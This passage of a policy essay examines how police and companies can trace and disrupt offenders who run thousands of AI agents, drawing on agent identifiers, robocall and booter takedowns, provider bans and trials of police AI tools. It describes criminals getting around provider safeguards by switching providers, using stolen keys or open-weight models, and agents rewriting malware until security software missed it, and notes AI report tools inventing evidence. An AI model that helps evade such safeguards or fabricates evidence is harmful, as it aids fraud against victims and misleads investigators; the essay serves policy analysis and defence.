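An operator who runs the model himself still leaves traces elsewhere, because he has to obtain computers, send messages to victims and receive the money. His own machines may hold the best evidence. An agent that works for weeks needs written notes to resume from, and the Chinese-speaking group with two student members saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. To use such evidence, police have to find the machine and be able to read what is on it.

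### Number plates for agents

If agents carried identification, investigators would have less to reconstruct afterwards. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance a unique identifier and attaching information such as which company runs it and which other instance created it. It includes a worked example about scam calls.

A user starts one agent, which creates many sub-agents, perhaps with several providers. Each sub-agent gives its identifier to a telephone company, which stores it with the record of every call. When victims complain, police take the identifiers from the call records and ask the providers about them, with a warrant if necessary. Police can then follow the links between instances back to the first agent and its user, and handle a thousand calls as one case.

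Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could probably trace the same calls through internet addresses, so in this example identifiers only save time and effort. Saving time on every case still helps a force with too few investigators. Identifiers also cover some gaps in the existing records. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an internet address can change or serve several people, and that an access key for one service doesn't show what the same agent did on another.

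The later paper adds what it calls identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person much as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper. Other drivers can read the plate, but only authorised people can look up the keeper's name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar principle, under which an agent's credentials would expire and the agent could not pass them on. These schemes have had little testing, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too early to say whether they would work at scale.

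Criminals could avoid identifying their agents by choosing a provider that issues no identifiers or by running their own models. A telephone company could refuse calls from unidentified agents, but an agent can pretend to be a person. Even an honest provider can lose track of which sessions are related, since a user can copy the text of one session into a new one that has no recorded connection to it. Criminals could also steal identifiers, and Chan and colleagues warn that police who relied too heavily on identifiers might accuse innocent people who lacked the means to prove the system wrong.

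Privacy is the other main concern. Someone who uses an agent for shopping, letters and medical questions would leave a record of much of their life under one identifier. Governments could force companies to reveal whose it was, so whistleblowers might reasonably stay silent. Keeping names confidential until a court orders their release reduces this danger, but a data breach could still expose everyone at once. For these reasons Chan and colleagues would still let agents without identifiers use services under tighter limits, and would start by using identifiers for activities such as large payments and contacting strangers. That starting point also seems sensible for fighting fraud, since a fraudster needs to do both.

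### Checking who rents the computers

Operators who run their own models may still rent the machines. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that cloud companies verify large customers much as banks do. A company would find out who the customer was and what the computing was for, check anyone the customer sublet it to, and keep records for later investigations. Police who traced an attack to a rented server would then get a verified name instead of an invented one.

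The scheme targets customers who rent enough computing to develop the most advanced models, and a criminal needs far less. Frkoo's searches ran on ten rented machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also watch for very large deployments of agents, which stand out because they use so much computing. That might catch an operator with a huge number of instances, but a more cautious one could split his work among several companies. Lowering the scheme's threshold would catch more criminals but would also require identity checks for a great many ordinary customers. A handful of companies supply most rented computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

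Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic described a criminal who built copies of verification websites that passed each visitor through to the real check. Once the visitor had proved his identity, the criminal took over the verified session. An account opened this way is in the visitor's name, so police who trace it will find a victim instead of the criminal.

### Evidence in another country

The record that identifies an operator is often abroad. The European Commission says that over half of criminal investigations now involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities ask another's to obtain the evidence. When the Commission proposed faster rules in 2018, it estimated the average wait at ten months.

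Those rules, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, began to apply on 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. Authorities in one country can now send an order straight to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Under the older European Investigation Order, this could take up to 120 days, ComplexDiscovery reports. The new orders apply wherever the data is stored, and it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* lists hosting companies, domain registrars, and email and messaging services among those covered.

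Response times matter more when each record only leads to the next, because police must make their requests one after another. Suppose they have to trace a fake shop from its web address to its registrar, then to an email provider, a hosting company, a reseller and finally a payment firm. If each of the five requests takes ten days, the trace takes 50 days. At 120 days each it takes 600 days, and at ten months each it takes more than four years. The operator in the earlier example, with 2,000 offences a day, would commit 100,000 in even the 50-day case.

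The regulation covers only data already stored at the time of an order, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains, so police can't use it to recover what a provider has deleted. They can order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, but if the provider deletes its logs after 72 hours, they have to issue the order within that time.

The new system also started before all member states were ready. In March 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the companion directive, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). On the day the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries.

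The UN General Assembly adopted a wider agreement, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires members to help one another obtain electronic evidence of serious crimes and to keep a contact point open at all hours. It takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. No country has to join, and members can refuse some requests. If an operator's server, bank and home are all in a country that won't cooperate, police elsewhere may learn his name but be unable to arrest him.

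## Stopping an operation without an arrest

Police who can't arrest the operator behind a thousand frauds may still be able to stop the frauds. If all his AI instances run through one account with a model provider, closing that account stops them all, whatever country he lives in. This kind of disruption differs from both punishment and target hardening.

Punishment falls on the offender after the crime, so someone has to identify him and reach him or his assets. Target hardening makes victims harder to attack. For a burglar who works from a van, a prison sentence is punishment, a stronger lock on a family's back door is target hardening, and towing away the van is disruption, which leaves him free to buy another.

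The main argument for disruption is that it saves investigators' time. If each offence takes five hours to investigate, 1,000 offences take 5,000 hours and 10,000 take 50,000. Finding and closing the account behind them might take 100 hours in either case. The best place to act is a choke point, a service that many offences depend on and few firms supply, such as card processing or call routing.

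Stopping an operation without an arrest works only if the instances share something that somebody can find and shut down, and that the operator can't quickly replace. In robocalling, spam and rented attacks on websites, a few people also direct machines at enormous scale, so these cases give some idea of how often both conditions hold.

### Five billion calls about car warranties

For several years, Americans kept getting recorded calls about their car's extended warranty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, traced billions of them to a network of companies that included Sumco Panama. Two Californians, Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, were central to it. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) reports about 5.19 billion calls to 550 million phone numbers between January and March 2021, or nearly 58 million a day. The network could run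 more than 15,000 calls at once, and it displayed over a million different caller numbers, matching each to the area code of the person it called.

The machines could dial and play a recording, but they couldn't hold a conversation. Anyone who pressed 1 reached a live operator, who asked about the car and passed the call to a sales agent.

Courts had banned Cox from telemarketing in 2013 and Jones in 2017, but their network was making calls by July 2018. On 7 July 2022 the Ohio Attorney General sued 22 defendants led by Cox, Jones and Jones's wife, Stacey Yim. The FCC timed its own action to coincide with the lawsuit, sending cease-and-desist letters and telling all American carriers that they could cut off the network's traffic. On 21 July it ordered them to do so.

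The calls fell very fast, according to figures from two call-blocking companies in the FCC's order. YouMail reported a drop of about 80 per cent by 20 July, and Robokiller counted nearly a billion car-warranty calls in June but fewer than seven million three months later, a drop of more than 99 per cent. In its press release, the FCC (2023) attributes a 99 per cent fall to its direction to carriers. The dates don't quite support that, because most of the fall came before the order. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023) describes how the FCC first permitted carriers to block the calls and then instructed them to. The permission, the letters and the lawsuit probably caused most of the fall, though the order may have stopped the callers from coming back through a less careful carrier.

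Punishment has been much slower. The FCC fined the companies $299,997,000, which is $9,000 for each call in a sample of 33,333. Spread over all the calls, the fine comes to less than six cents each. The companies neither paid nor replied. The FCC can't go to court to collect its own fines, so it referred this one to the Justice Department in September 2023. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) shows that the government collected no robocall fines in 2024. Commsrisk's *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, a hostile commentary in the trade press, quotes an earlier edition that reported the same for January 2022 to November 2023.

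In August 2026 a federal court in Ohio ordered Jones, Yim, another associate and 13 companies to pay $83.7 million within ten days, according to TCPAWorld's *Aaron Michael Jones Ordered to Pay $83,716,500.00 Within 10 Days* (2026). It was a default judgment, which a court can issue when defendants don't contest the case, so Ohio may never collect much of the money. The calls had largely stopped four years earlier. In a second case, the Ohio Attorney General and others won judgments of $244.7 million against John Spiller and Jakob Mears. The court largely suspended the judgments because the two men could not pay, and instead banned them from telemarketing, though Cox and Jones had already ignored similar bans.

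Cutting off the calls took weeks, while attempts to punish the callers took years and seem to have recovered little. But the network had been running for at least four years before the letters went out, and disruption was quick only once investigators knew whose traffic to block.

Americans also didn't end up with many fewer robocalls. According to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, YouMail's annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, and was 52.5 billion in 2025. Before July 2022, YouMail saw nearly 30 million car-warranty calls a day that got past carriers' filters. That rate amounts to almost 11 billion calls a year, about a fifth of the total. If the total never moved by more than about five billion, other calls must have replaced over half of them.

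Some of the replacements may have been harmless, since the total includes appointment and payment reminders. But YouMail's chief executive puts unwanted telemarketing and scam calls at nearly 30 billion a year and says the number is still growing. More recently, ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports a slight improvement in the total, to 48.7 billion calls in the latest twelve months, the lowest such figure since September 2022, although the monthly count has been rising again. Newer campaigns that offer loans spread their calls over thousands of numbers and often make only a few from each, so blocking a number stops few calls.

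The carriers stopped one operation very effectively but did little about robocalls in general. Stopping one operation may matter more than reducing the overall problem when an offender runs thousands of AI instances, because they all belong to a single operation. If he commits a large share of all offences of some type, stopping him is very valuable even if rivals later replace him.

### Websites that come back in a day

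A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with junk traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters rent out these attacks from a few dollars a month, mostly to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. One or two people running a booter can be responsible for an enormous number of attacks, much like one offender running thousands of AI instances.

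Police seized the web addresses of 15 booters in December 2018. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a post on an internet registry's blog, describes one that had registered a spare address in advance. Three days after the seizure, the new site was among the million most visited in the world. The seizure also probably didn't affect the badly configured machines that the attacks bounced off, so other booters could keep using them.

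A larger operation followed in December 2022. The FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then working, and police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened next. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose the targets and so had some stake in the result, but they relied on several independent counts of attacks.

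| Source of the count | Attacks a week before | Attacks a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | about 45,000 | about 25,000 |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | about 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| NetScout, a security company (attack type typical of booters) | about 100,000 | about 70,000 |
| The booters' own published totals | about 55 million | about 45 million |

All four sources show a fall, but the sizes aren't comparable because the sources cover different parts of the market and booters have a reason to exaggerate. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40 per cent, and it lasted six weeks at most. Even that may overstate the seizure's effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall the Christmas before, when there had been no comparable seizure.

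Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. All of those booters returned, typically within two days, and none of the sources showed a clear effect on attacks.

The revived sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, though, presumably because many customers could not find them or no longer trusted them. Attacks recovered anyway because new small booters opened and the two biggest, which claimed over half of all attacks, had survived both rounds of seizures.

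Missing the largest suppliers mattered because the trade between booters was also concentrated. Some booters had no attack machines of their own and passed their orders to a larger booter. Ten of the seized booters received 97 per cent of the automated orders that reached the seized sites, and those orders fell by about 80 per cent within a week of the first seizures.

*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post by the researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that police are unlikely to destroy the booter market and should aim to keep it unstable and drive away casual users. Conversations on criminal forums give this some support, showing that users became more worried about getting caught and some booter operators quit.

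That strategy depends on customers, which many parallel offenders don't have. A booter loses its income when customers can't find it, but a fraudster who runs his own instances can move to a new server and keep working through the same list of victims. The dating-app studio is an exception because its victims had to install an app and keep using it. Removing its apps from the stores would have hurt it much as losing a web address hurt the booters.

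The cheapest measure in the campaign against booters also targeted customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people in Britain that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the difference disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. A similar warning that fraud is a crime might deter a student who is thinking of lending a bank account to an operator with a thousand instances, though it won't deter the operator.

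### Choosing something slow to replace

How much a shutdown achieves depends on how long the operator ran beforehand and how long he takes to recover. Suppose he runs for *L* days before each shutdown and then needs *R* days to get back to full strength. Repeated shutdowns prevent this share of his offences:

*R* / (*L* + *R*)

| Days running before each shutdown | Days needed to return | Share of offences prevented |
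|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 3% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 97% |

An operator who can return in a day loses almost nothing to a monthly shutdown. Police can make him lose more by finding him sooner or by taking away something he needs longer to replace. To find him sooner, police must repeat the work each time he returns, so the advantage of a single action against a shared service shrinks with each return.

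Agents are likely to shorten *R* for anything that software can set up. The Russian espionage group already had automated workflows to choose and register web addresses and configure the servers that sent its deceptive emails. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around a new security measure faster than defenders can deploy it. If an operator keeps spare accounts ready, as the booter did with its spare web address, *R* is close to zero. He can also split his instances evenly among 20 accounts. Closing one account then stops only a twentieth of the instances and alerts him to move the rest.

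Payment services are usually harder to replace, and the best-known evidence comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the advertised sites to find out who handled each stage of the business. They found that a handful of banks processed the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, software and counterfeit goods. A spammer who loses his web address can register another in minutes, but to replace his payment service he needs a bank to accept him as a merchant.

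Their finding shows where spam was vulnerable, but not what criminals do once somebody cuts off the payments. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts connected with booters, and the booters' revenue fell significantly, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues recount. The booters then switched to cryptocurrency, and the trade continued.

Whether criminals can switch payment methods like that depends on who is paying. A teenager who wants to win a game may be willing to learn to use Bitcoin. Someone buying cheap pills from an email probably won't bother, so cutting off card payments disrupts spam more than booters. A company whose data is held to ransom will pay in whatever form the criminal demands. For AI-run crime, cutting off card payments should therefore work best against fake shops, fake subscriptions and the dating apps, and worst against extortion.

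### Choke points for AI agents

An operator with many instances needs a model, computers to run them on, a way to reach victims and a way to receive money. Cutting off any one of these could stop the operation, but he can find another supplier more easily for some than for others.

The model provider can act fastest. It can stop a session in the middle of a crime, and it can refuse one harmful request without closing the account. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that detect and block requests such as those to build ransomware or steal data in bulk. Because these safeguards are automated, they can keep up with far more instances than detectives can. But an operator who loses access to one provider can try another, use a stolen key, or download an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

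An offender who uses open-weight models still needs computers, but many companies could have supplied the ten machines that frkoo rented. Cutting off access to computers is an effective way to stop an operation only when it needs hundreds of powerful machines, which few companies can supply.

Telephone networks and payment firms handle the calls and payments that a crime relies on, so they can act without knowing which model the operator used. A carrier can block a fraudulent call whether its voice came from Claude, an open-weight model or a recording. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that its rules on artificial voices in calls also cover AI-generated voices. Regulators like to deal with carriers because a phone company has customers and an office, so it can't easily ignore them. After Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters calls imitating President Biden's voice, the FCC fined him $6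 million and had to refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom over the caller ID on those calls, and the company settled within months.

AI may make fraudulent calls harder for carriers to recognise. The car-warranty network stood out because it had to make a vast number of calls to find a few people willing to press 1 and talk to a salesperson. An operation using AI agents that can hold the whole conversation might earn as much from far fewer calls, especially if the agents choose whom to call. If it made 500 calls, each a different conversation, a carrier looking for millions of identical recordings would miss them.

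### When a company does the policing

The FCC told carriers whose calls they could block, but model providers make most of these decisions themselves. They look for abuse, investigate it, decide what happened and close the account. This private enforcement already handles many cases. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed were a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned over twelve months. In a period of similar length, England and Wales brought 61 charges for computer misuse. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic has customers in many countries and a ban needs much less proof than a conviction. Still, the comparison suggests that a single company can act against more suspected hackers than a national justice system does.

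Bans are so fast partly because they require a lower standard of proof. A company can close an account for breaking its usage policy without showing that anyone committed a crime, learning the customer's real name or waiting for a court. By contrast, the FCC had to publish its evidence against the car-warranty network and give the companies 30 days to respond before it fined them.

A ban leaves the operator free and doesn't by itself alert anyone else to him. If he opens an account with another provider, that provider starts without knowing what the first one saw. Police who never hear about the ban can't link it to victims' complaints, and the victims may not find out that anyone has identified the cause of their losses.

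Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge what is appropriate. Guru and colleagues also describe regular sharing of technical indicators and investigative findings with partners in government and industry. Indicators such as a server's address or a malicious file help others block the same attack. To make an arrest, a detective also needs payment records, conversations and evidence of who used the account.

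A company has good reasons to stop abuse, but its interests differ from the public's. It may prefer to close an account quietly when full disclosure would embarrass it or worry its customers. It may also focus on attacks against large businesses and do little about a fraud that takes £50 from each victim. Police are also most likely to drop these small frauds, so some operators could escape action by both the company and the police.

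Police may want the company to wait before banning an operator. A banned operator will know that someone has noticed him, and he may destroy evidence before investigators can find his machines. When police closed AlphaBay, an illegal online market, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. Leaving Hansa open gave the police information they would have lost by closing it at once.

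Waiting allows much more harm with a parallel offender. At 2,000 offences a day, as in the earlier example, a week of observation allows another 14,000. A provider could perhaps reduce the harm by letting the instances run while blocking the steps that hurt victims, but a careful operator would notice that his crimes had stopped working. At that rate of offending, it seems better to preserve the records and then close the account immediately, even if that makes an arrest less likely.

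### Stolen keys and honest customers

If the operator uses a stolen key, the provider can stop him only by cancelling a victim's key. A business may run its customer service or accounts through that key, and those systems will stop until it installs a new one. The operator may need only seconds to switch to the next key on his list, so the business could lose more working time than he does.

Police could try to make stolen keys harder to buy. Before the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, though interest faded within about a week of its peak. A fake shop for stolen keys might work similarly, since buyers in that market already have reason to be suspicious. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions about entrapment and accidental harm.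 A shop that supplied working keys would help criminals, so police would have to sell keys that didn't work or gave access only to a monitored system.

Disruption can also affect people uninvolved in the crime. The FCC's order covered suspected illegal calls from the phone companies that had received its letters, as well as calls by Cox and Jones, so a cautious carrier might have blocked all calls from those companies, including those of any honest customers. Security testers have a similar problem with model providers, because breaking into a client's network with permission looks a lot like breaking in without it. Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets people who do defensive work make some requests it would otherwise restrict.

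Automatic bans can cut off more honest customers than criminals when nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million business customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its software flags 95 of the criminals and one in every thousand honest customers. Banning every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 legitimate businesses along with the 95 criminals. Staff could review each flagged account before closing it, but at half an hour per account that would take one person nearly 14 weeks, and the criminals' instances would keep running until someone reviewed their accounts.

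## Whether investigators can multiply as fast as offenders

The reviewer who needs 14 weeks to check flagged accounts would finish much sooner with help from AI agents, and so would a detective. This suggests a simple response to parallel offenders: if criminals have powerful AI, police and courts should have it too. Investigators can copy an instance almost immediately, just as operators can.

This symmetry argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what the person directing it wants. Police could then give enforcement to AI agents like any other task. These agents could examine what a suspect's agents had done, work out what the suspect's agents were for, and spot illegal behaviour better than human officers can. Policing AI might even be easier than policing people, because lawmakers could give AI systems fewer rights and require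 developers to make them easy to inspect.

The argument fails without alignment, because the police can't depend on their own agents, but alignment also gives criminals obedient agents. In *Law Following AI 3*, Cullen O'Keefe refers back to his argument that an AI that faithfully serves its user's intentions would by default have incentives to break the law. An owner who expects little risk could set a goal and avoid asking how the agent achieves it. The natural remedy is to hold the owner responsible for whatever the agent does, but the police must first identify the owner.

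Today's models also make mistakes, which are a bigger problem for the police than for criminals. When Claude gave the hackers in GTG-1002 passwords that didn't work, they lost some time checking them. If an AI agent working for the police gives a detective the wrong name, an innocent person may be arrested. The same model is therefore more useful to the offender than to the investigator, at least until its error rate is very low.

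### Objections to the symmetry argument

An AI could learn how much human investigators can check and then produce more. For example, an operator might send more and more false reports until the police slow down, then keep sending them at that rate. If alignment is solved, the police can have AI do the checking. That should work for sorting reports, but it helps less later in a case, when the law requires a person to decide.

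Agents may also find new ways to hide. Criminals have always looked for new hiding places, and police agents can find new ways to detect them. But the offender can test his methods in private, as the Russian espionage group did when its agents kept rewriting a tool until security software missed it. Police have the advantage that, if they keep the evidence, they can search it again with a better model in five years, and the operator can't go back and hide his old offences more carefully.

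A third difficulty is that investigation starts after the harm. Defenders of the argument reply that enforcement also deters, since even people with no moral objection to a crime usually avoid it if they expect to be punished. But operators who run little risk of being caught are unlikely to be deterred, so police would first have to get much better at catching them. Faster investigation would still reduce the harm done by an operator who keeps offending until he is arrested, but it would not prevent a single attack that was catastrophic on its first day. To prevent that, the authorities would have to monitor agents continuously, which could take away much of the autonomy that makes agents useful.

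### Which parts of a case can be copied

A detective can start a hundred instances to search a hundred hard drives, but he can't start a hundred judges.

| Stage | What software can multiply | What still takes a person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | comparing and ranking them | deciding which to drop |
| Footage and devices | searching, transcribing, translating | seizing the device, confirming what matters |
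| Following money | matching transfers across accounts | obtaining the records lawfully |
| Warrants | drafting the application | persuading a judge |
| Interviews | transcripts and suggested questions | talking to victims and suspects |
| Disclosure | redaction and a first sort | deciding what the defence must see |
| Arrest | almost nothing | officers at the door |
| Trial | summaries and drafts | judge, jury, lawyers and witnesses |

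Disclosure means giving the defence any evidence that might help it. Software can do part of this work, since it can read 200,000 messages faster than any officer, but a person still has to answer for what the prosecution left out.

The hours that remain set a limit on how much AI can help. If software removes a share *p* of the hours in an average case and the same staff do the rest, the number of cases they can finish rises by at most

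1 / (1 − *p*)

Removing 70 per cent of the hours each case takes would let investigators finish 3.3 times as many cases, and removing 95 per cent would let them finish 20 times as many. These are upper limits because they assume the removed work takes no time. If that 70 per cent of the work were done ten times faster instead, investigators would finish 2.7 times as many cases.

GTG-1002 faced the same limit, which capped its gain from AI at five to ten times. To match that, investigators would have to cut the hours their work takes by 80 to 90 per cent. Their remaining tasks are also harder to give up, because a police force can't choose to stop holding trials the way an operator can choose to stop reviewing his agents' work.

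The table gives an idea of the effect these multiples would have, starting from the 5,530 fraud charges and 1.2 million recorded frauds in England in the year to March 2025.

| Share of case hours removed | Maximum increase | Charges a year | Share of recorded frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5,530 | 0.45% |
| 70% | 3.3 times | about 18,400 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | about 55,300 | 4.5% |
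| 95% | 20 times | about 110,600 | 9.0% |

Even in the last row, the charge rate for fraud only reaches about the rate for theft. That row also assumes that prosecutors and courts keep pace, and that police have enough leads. The bureau referred about 50,700 frauds to police forces that year, so the last two rows would require more charges than there were referred cases. Waiting time is a separate limit, because a detective with unlimited software still waits ten days for each foreign company's records.

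The prospects look better against parallel offenders, because police have to match the number of operators rather than the number of offences. In the earlier model with 100 operators, each faced a 5 per cent risk of being identified in a year. With 3.3 times as many investigations the risk is about 15 per cent, and with 20 times as many it is 63 per cent. An increase in investigations that would barely change the charge rate for fraud could therefore substantially raise the risk for a small number of very busy operators, provided their methods don't hide them equally well in every case.

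### What the British government expects

In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre to test AI tools and supply them to the police forces of England and Wales. It has £75 million in funding over three years. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* reports two early successes. Software reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. The instant translation of data equivalent to half a million e-books led to the arrest of an organised crime gang.

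These are the government's own examples, and it presumably chose good ones. Searching 800 hours of footage in three hours is 267 times faster than playing it all through once. Detectives would rarely watch all of it, since they can skip the empty stretches and choose the most likely cameras, so the software probably saved them less time than that. The announcement also doesn't say whether anyone checked what the software had missed. Still, searching footage seems like a good use of AI, because an officer can confirm a match by watching one short clip.

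The policing minister, Sarah Jones, expects PoliceAI to free up as much time as 3,000 extra officers would provide. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reports an earlier forecast that automating work such as disclosure, case files and CCTV analysis would free up six million hours a year. That is 2,000 hours for each of 3,000 officers, or about a year's full-time work, so these may be the same forecast in different units.

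The Police Foundation's figures for 2021 imply a workforce of about 135,000, so the forecast 3,000 more would be an increase of only about 2 per cent, far below a multiple of 3.3. If all the freed time went to fraud and cybercrime, it would about double the number of people working on them, but Jones wants to put the officers back "in our communities", which sounds more like neighbourhood patrols.

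The forecast also depends on work that has just begun. Up to ten forces will test AI for sorting, summarising and disclosing digital evidence during 2026-27, and the Home Office plans to extend the AI to every force in 2027. Digital evidence is the right place to look for savings, given the backlog of devices. The Home Office also expects redaction software to save a million hours a year if all 43 forces use it.

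### What happened when researchers measured the time

The best test so far is of a more routine task, writing police reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. About half of them used Draft One, which drafts reports from body camera audio, and the others wrote reports as usual. Publicity from Axon, the police equipment company that makes Draft One, had quoted an officer as saying that his colleagues spent 82 per cent less time on reports.

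The trial covered 755 reports and found no significant time saving. Some reports stayed open for many hours, which makes the overall average hard to interpret, but the result was the same without them. Among reports that took less than four hours, officers with AI took two minutes longer on average, with a margin of error from about six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. An 82 per cent saving would have been about 40 minutes. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no effect.

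Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common offences, and that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property. Matthew Barter, a co-author who works for the Manchester police, told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that checking and correcting the drafts probably took time too. Officers still had a strong impression that the tool made them more efficient, which Barter thinks is because it left them with less thinking to do.

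The trial took place in one department in 2024, with a version of ChatGPT that is now far behind the best models. An agent that could fill in the forms might do some of the data entry that Draft One left to officers. Better models might make fewer errors, but officers would still have to check any document they must swear is accurate.

Police departments' trials of Draft One have produced conflicting results. In Fort Collins, Colorado, officers took an average of eight minutes per report with it and 23 without it, according to the public broadcaster KQED. If officers used it mainly for simple incidents, that would explain some of the gap. Anchorage police dropped the product after three months. The department's deputy chief, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, had hoped it would save significant time, but reviewing the drafts reduced the savings.

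Police in Hertfordshire, England, tried an AI tool on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. It drafted a witness statement from the recording in two or three minutes, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, calculate that it lengthened the work by 18.5 minutes per incident. Officers had to check the draft, and they had to keep every version because the defence was entitled to see what had changed, which meant at least three extra documents for a case that went to court.

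The tool also invented evidence. In one draft, the witness appeared to say that a man had "a known history of violence", which nobody had mentioned in the interview. Another added clear weather and an unobstructed view. The developers later removed most of these errors, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird still worry about the subtle ones that a tired officer would miss.

This was a first version, tested without random assignment, and its evaluators call the evidence on productivity inconclusive. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties reported larger savings. The longer calls may reflect more careful interviews.

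Video calls, a much simpler technology used in the same control room, seem to have saved far more time. A call used 43 minutes of officer time on average, while sending officers to an incident used four hours and 18 minutes, six times as much. Officers still visited the urgent cases, so the two averages cover different kinds of incident, but avoiding a journey probably saves more time than drafting a statement faster.

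AI drafts could still save time later if supervisors sent fewer of them back. Adams et al. tested this by asking 92 experienced supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They approved about 22 per cent of each kind, so there was no sign of a saving at that stage. The supervisors could not tell which reports were which, but they rated the AI reports lower for accuracy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes these tools, describes the difference as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The difference was only just statistically significant, and supervisors' ratings do not directly count errors, so I would treat it as a warning more than a finding about AI reports in general.

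All of this evidence concerns writing, where someone has to vouch for every sentence. Searching may be different. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tests whether AI can review body-camera footage well enough to replicate an earlier study by human observers. Reviewing footage is closer to what an investigator needs, but even a perfect search tool would not shorten the interviews, the disclosure decisions or the trial.

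### How quickly police can adopt it

An operator can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a police force has to buy it, test it and train people to use it, and the evidence it produces has to stand up in court. This delay weakens the symmetry argument that police could have the same tools as criminals. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which will examine whether police technology delivers its intended benefits, notes that the government abandoned an attempt to modernise the Police National Database because the work failed to meet standards of time, cost and quality.

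In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a study with Lancaster University. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) finds that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Lancaster University's summary is titled *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. That conclusion is an informed judgement based on four months of research and interviews with officials, police and companies, not a measurement of what police can do.

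The study's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. It would collect data from all British police on how criminal groups use AI, work with companies to make misuse harder, and help police adopt AI to disrupt those groups. Collecting the data in one place would be especially useful against an offender who runs thousands of AI instances, because his victims may report him to dozens of forces.

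The taskforce does not appear in the government's launch announcement for PoliceAI. The nearest equivalent is a Policing AI Threat Hub, which will lead the national police response to AI-enabled crime. The announcement covers deepfakes in the most detail, and the government promises forces detection tools and training. It doesn't mention a central record of how criminal groups use AI, although the hub could keep one. The National Crime Agency is due to become part of a new National Police Service, so any specialist unit would also have to survive a reorganisation.

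The centre's funding has also been uncertain. In January 2026, techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology* put it at £115 million. At the centre's launch in June, the figure was £75 million, but that was part of a wider £140 million programme, so the government may have divided the money differently. *Police.AI*, a comment from the defence and security think tank RUSI, makes a strong case for using AI to handle large amounts of data but warns that results will require "more than a new name".

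### Bots that keep fraudsters talking

AI can also act against scams without waiting for an investigation. A scam-baiting bot answers a fraudster in place of a victim and keeps the conversation going. This works because a human fraudster's time is limited. If he is on the phone six hours a day and bots take up half that time, he has three hours left for real people.

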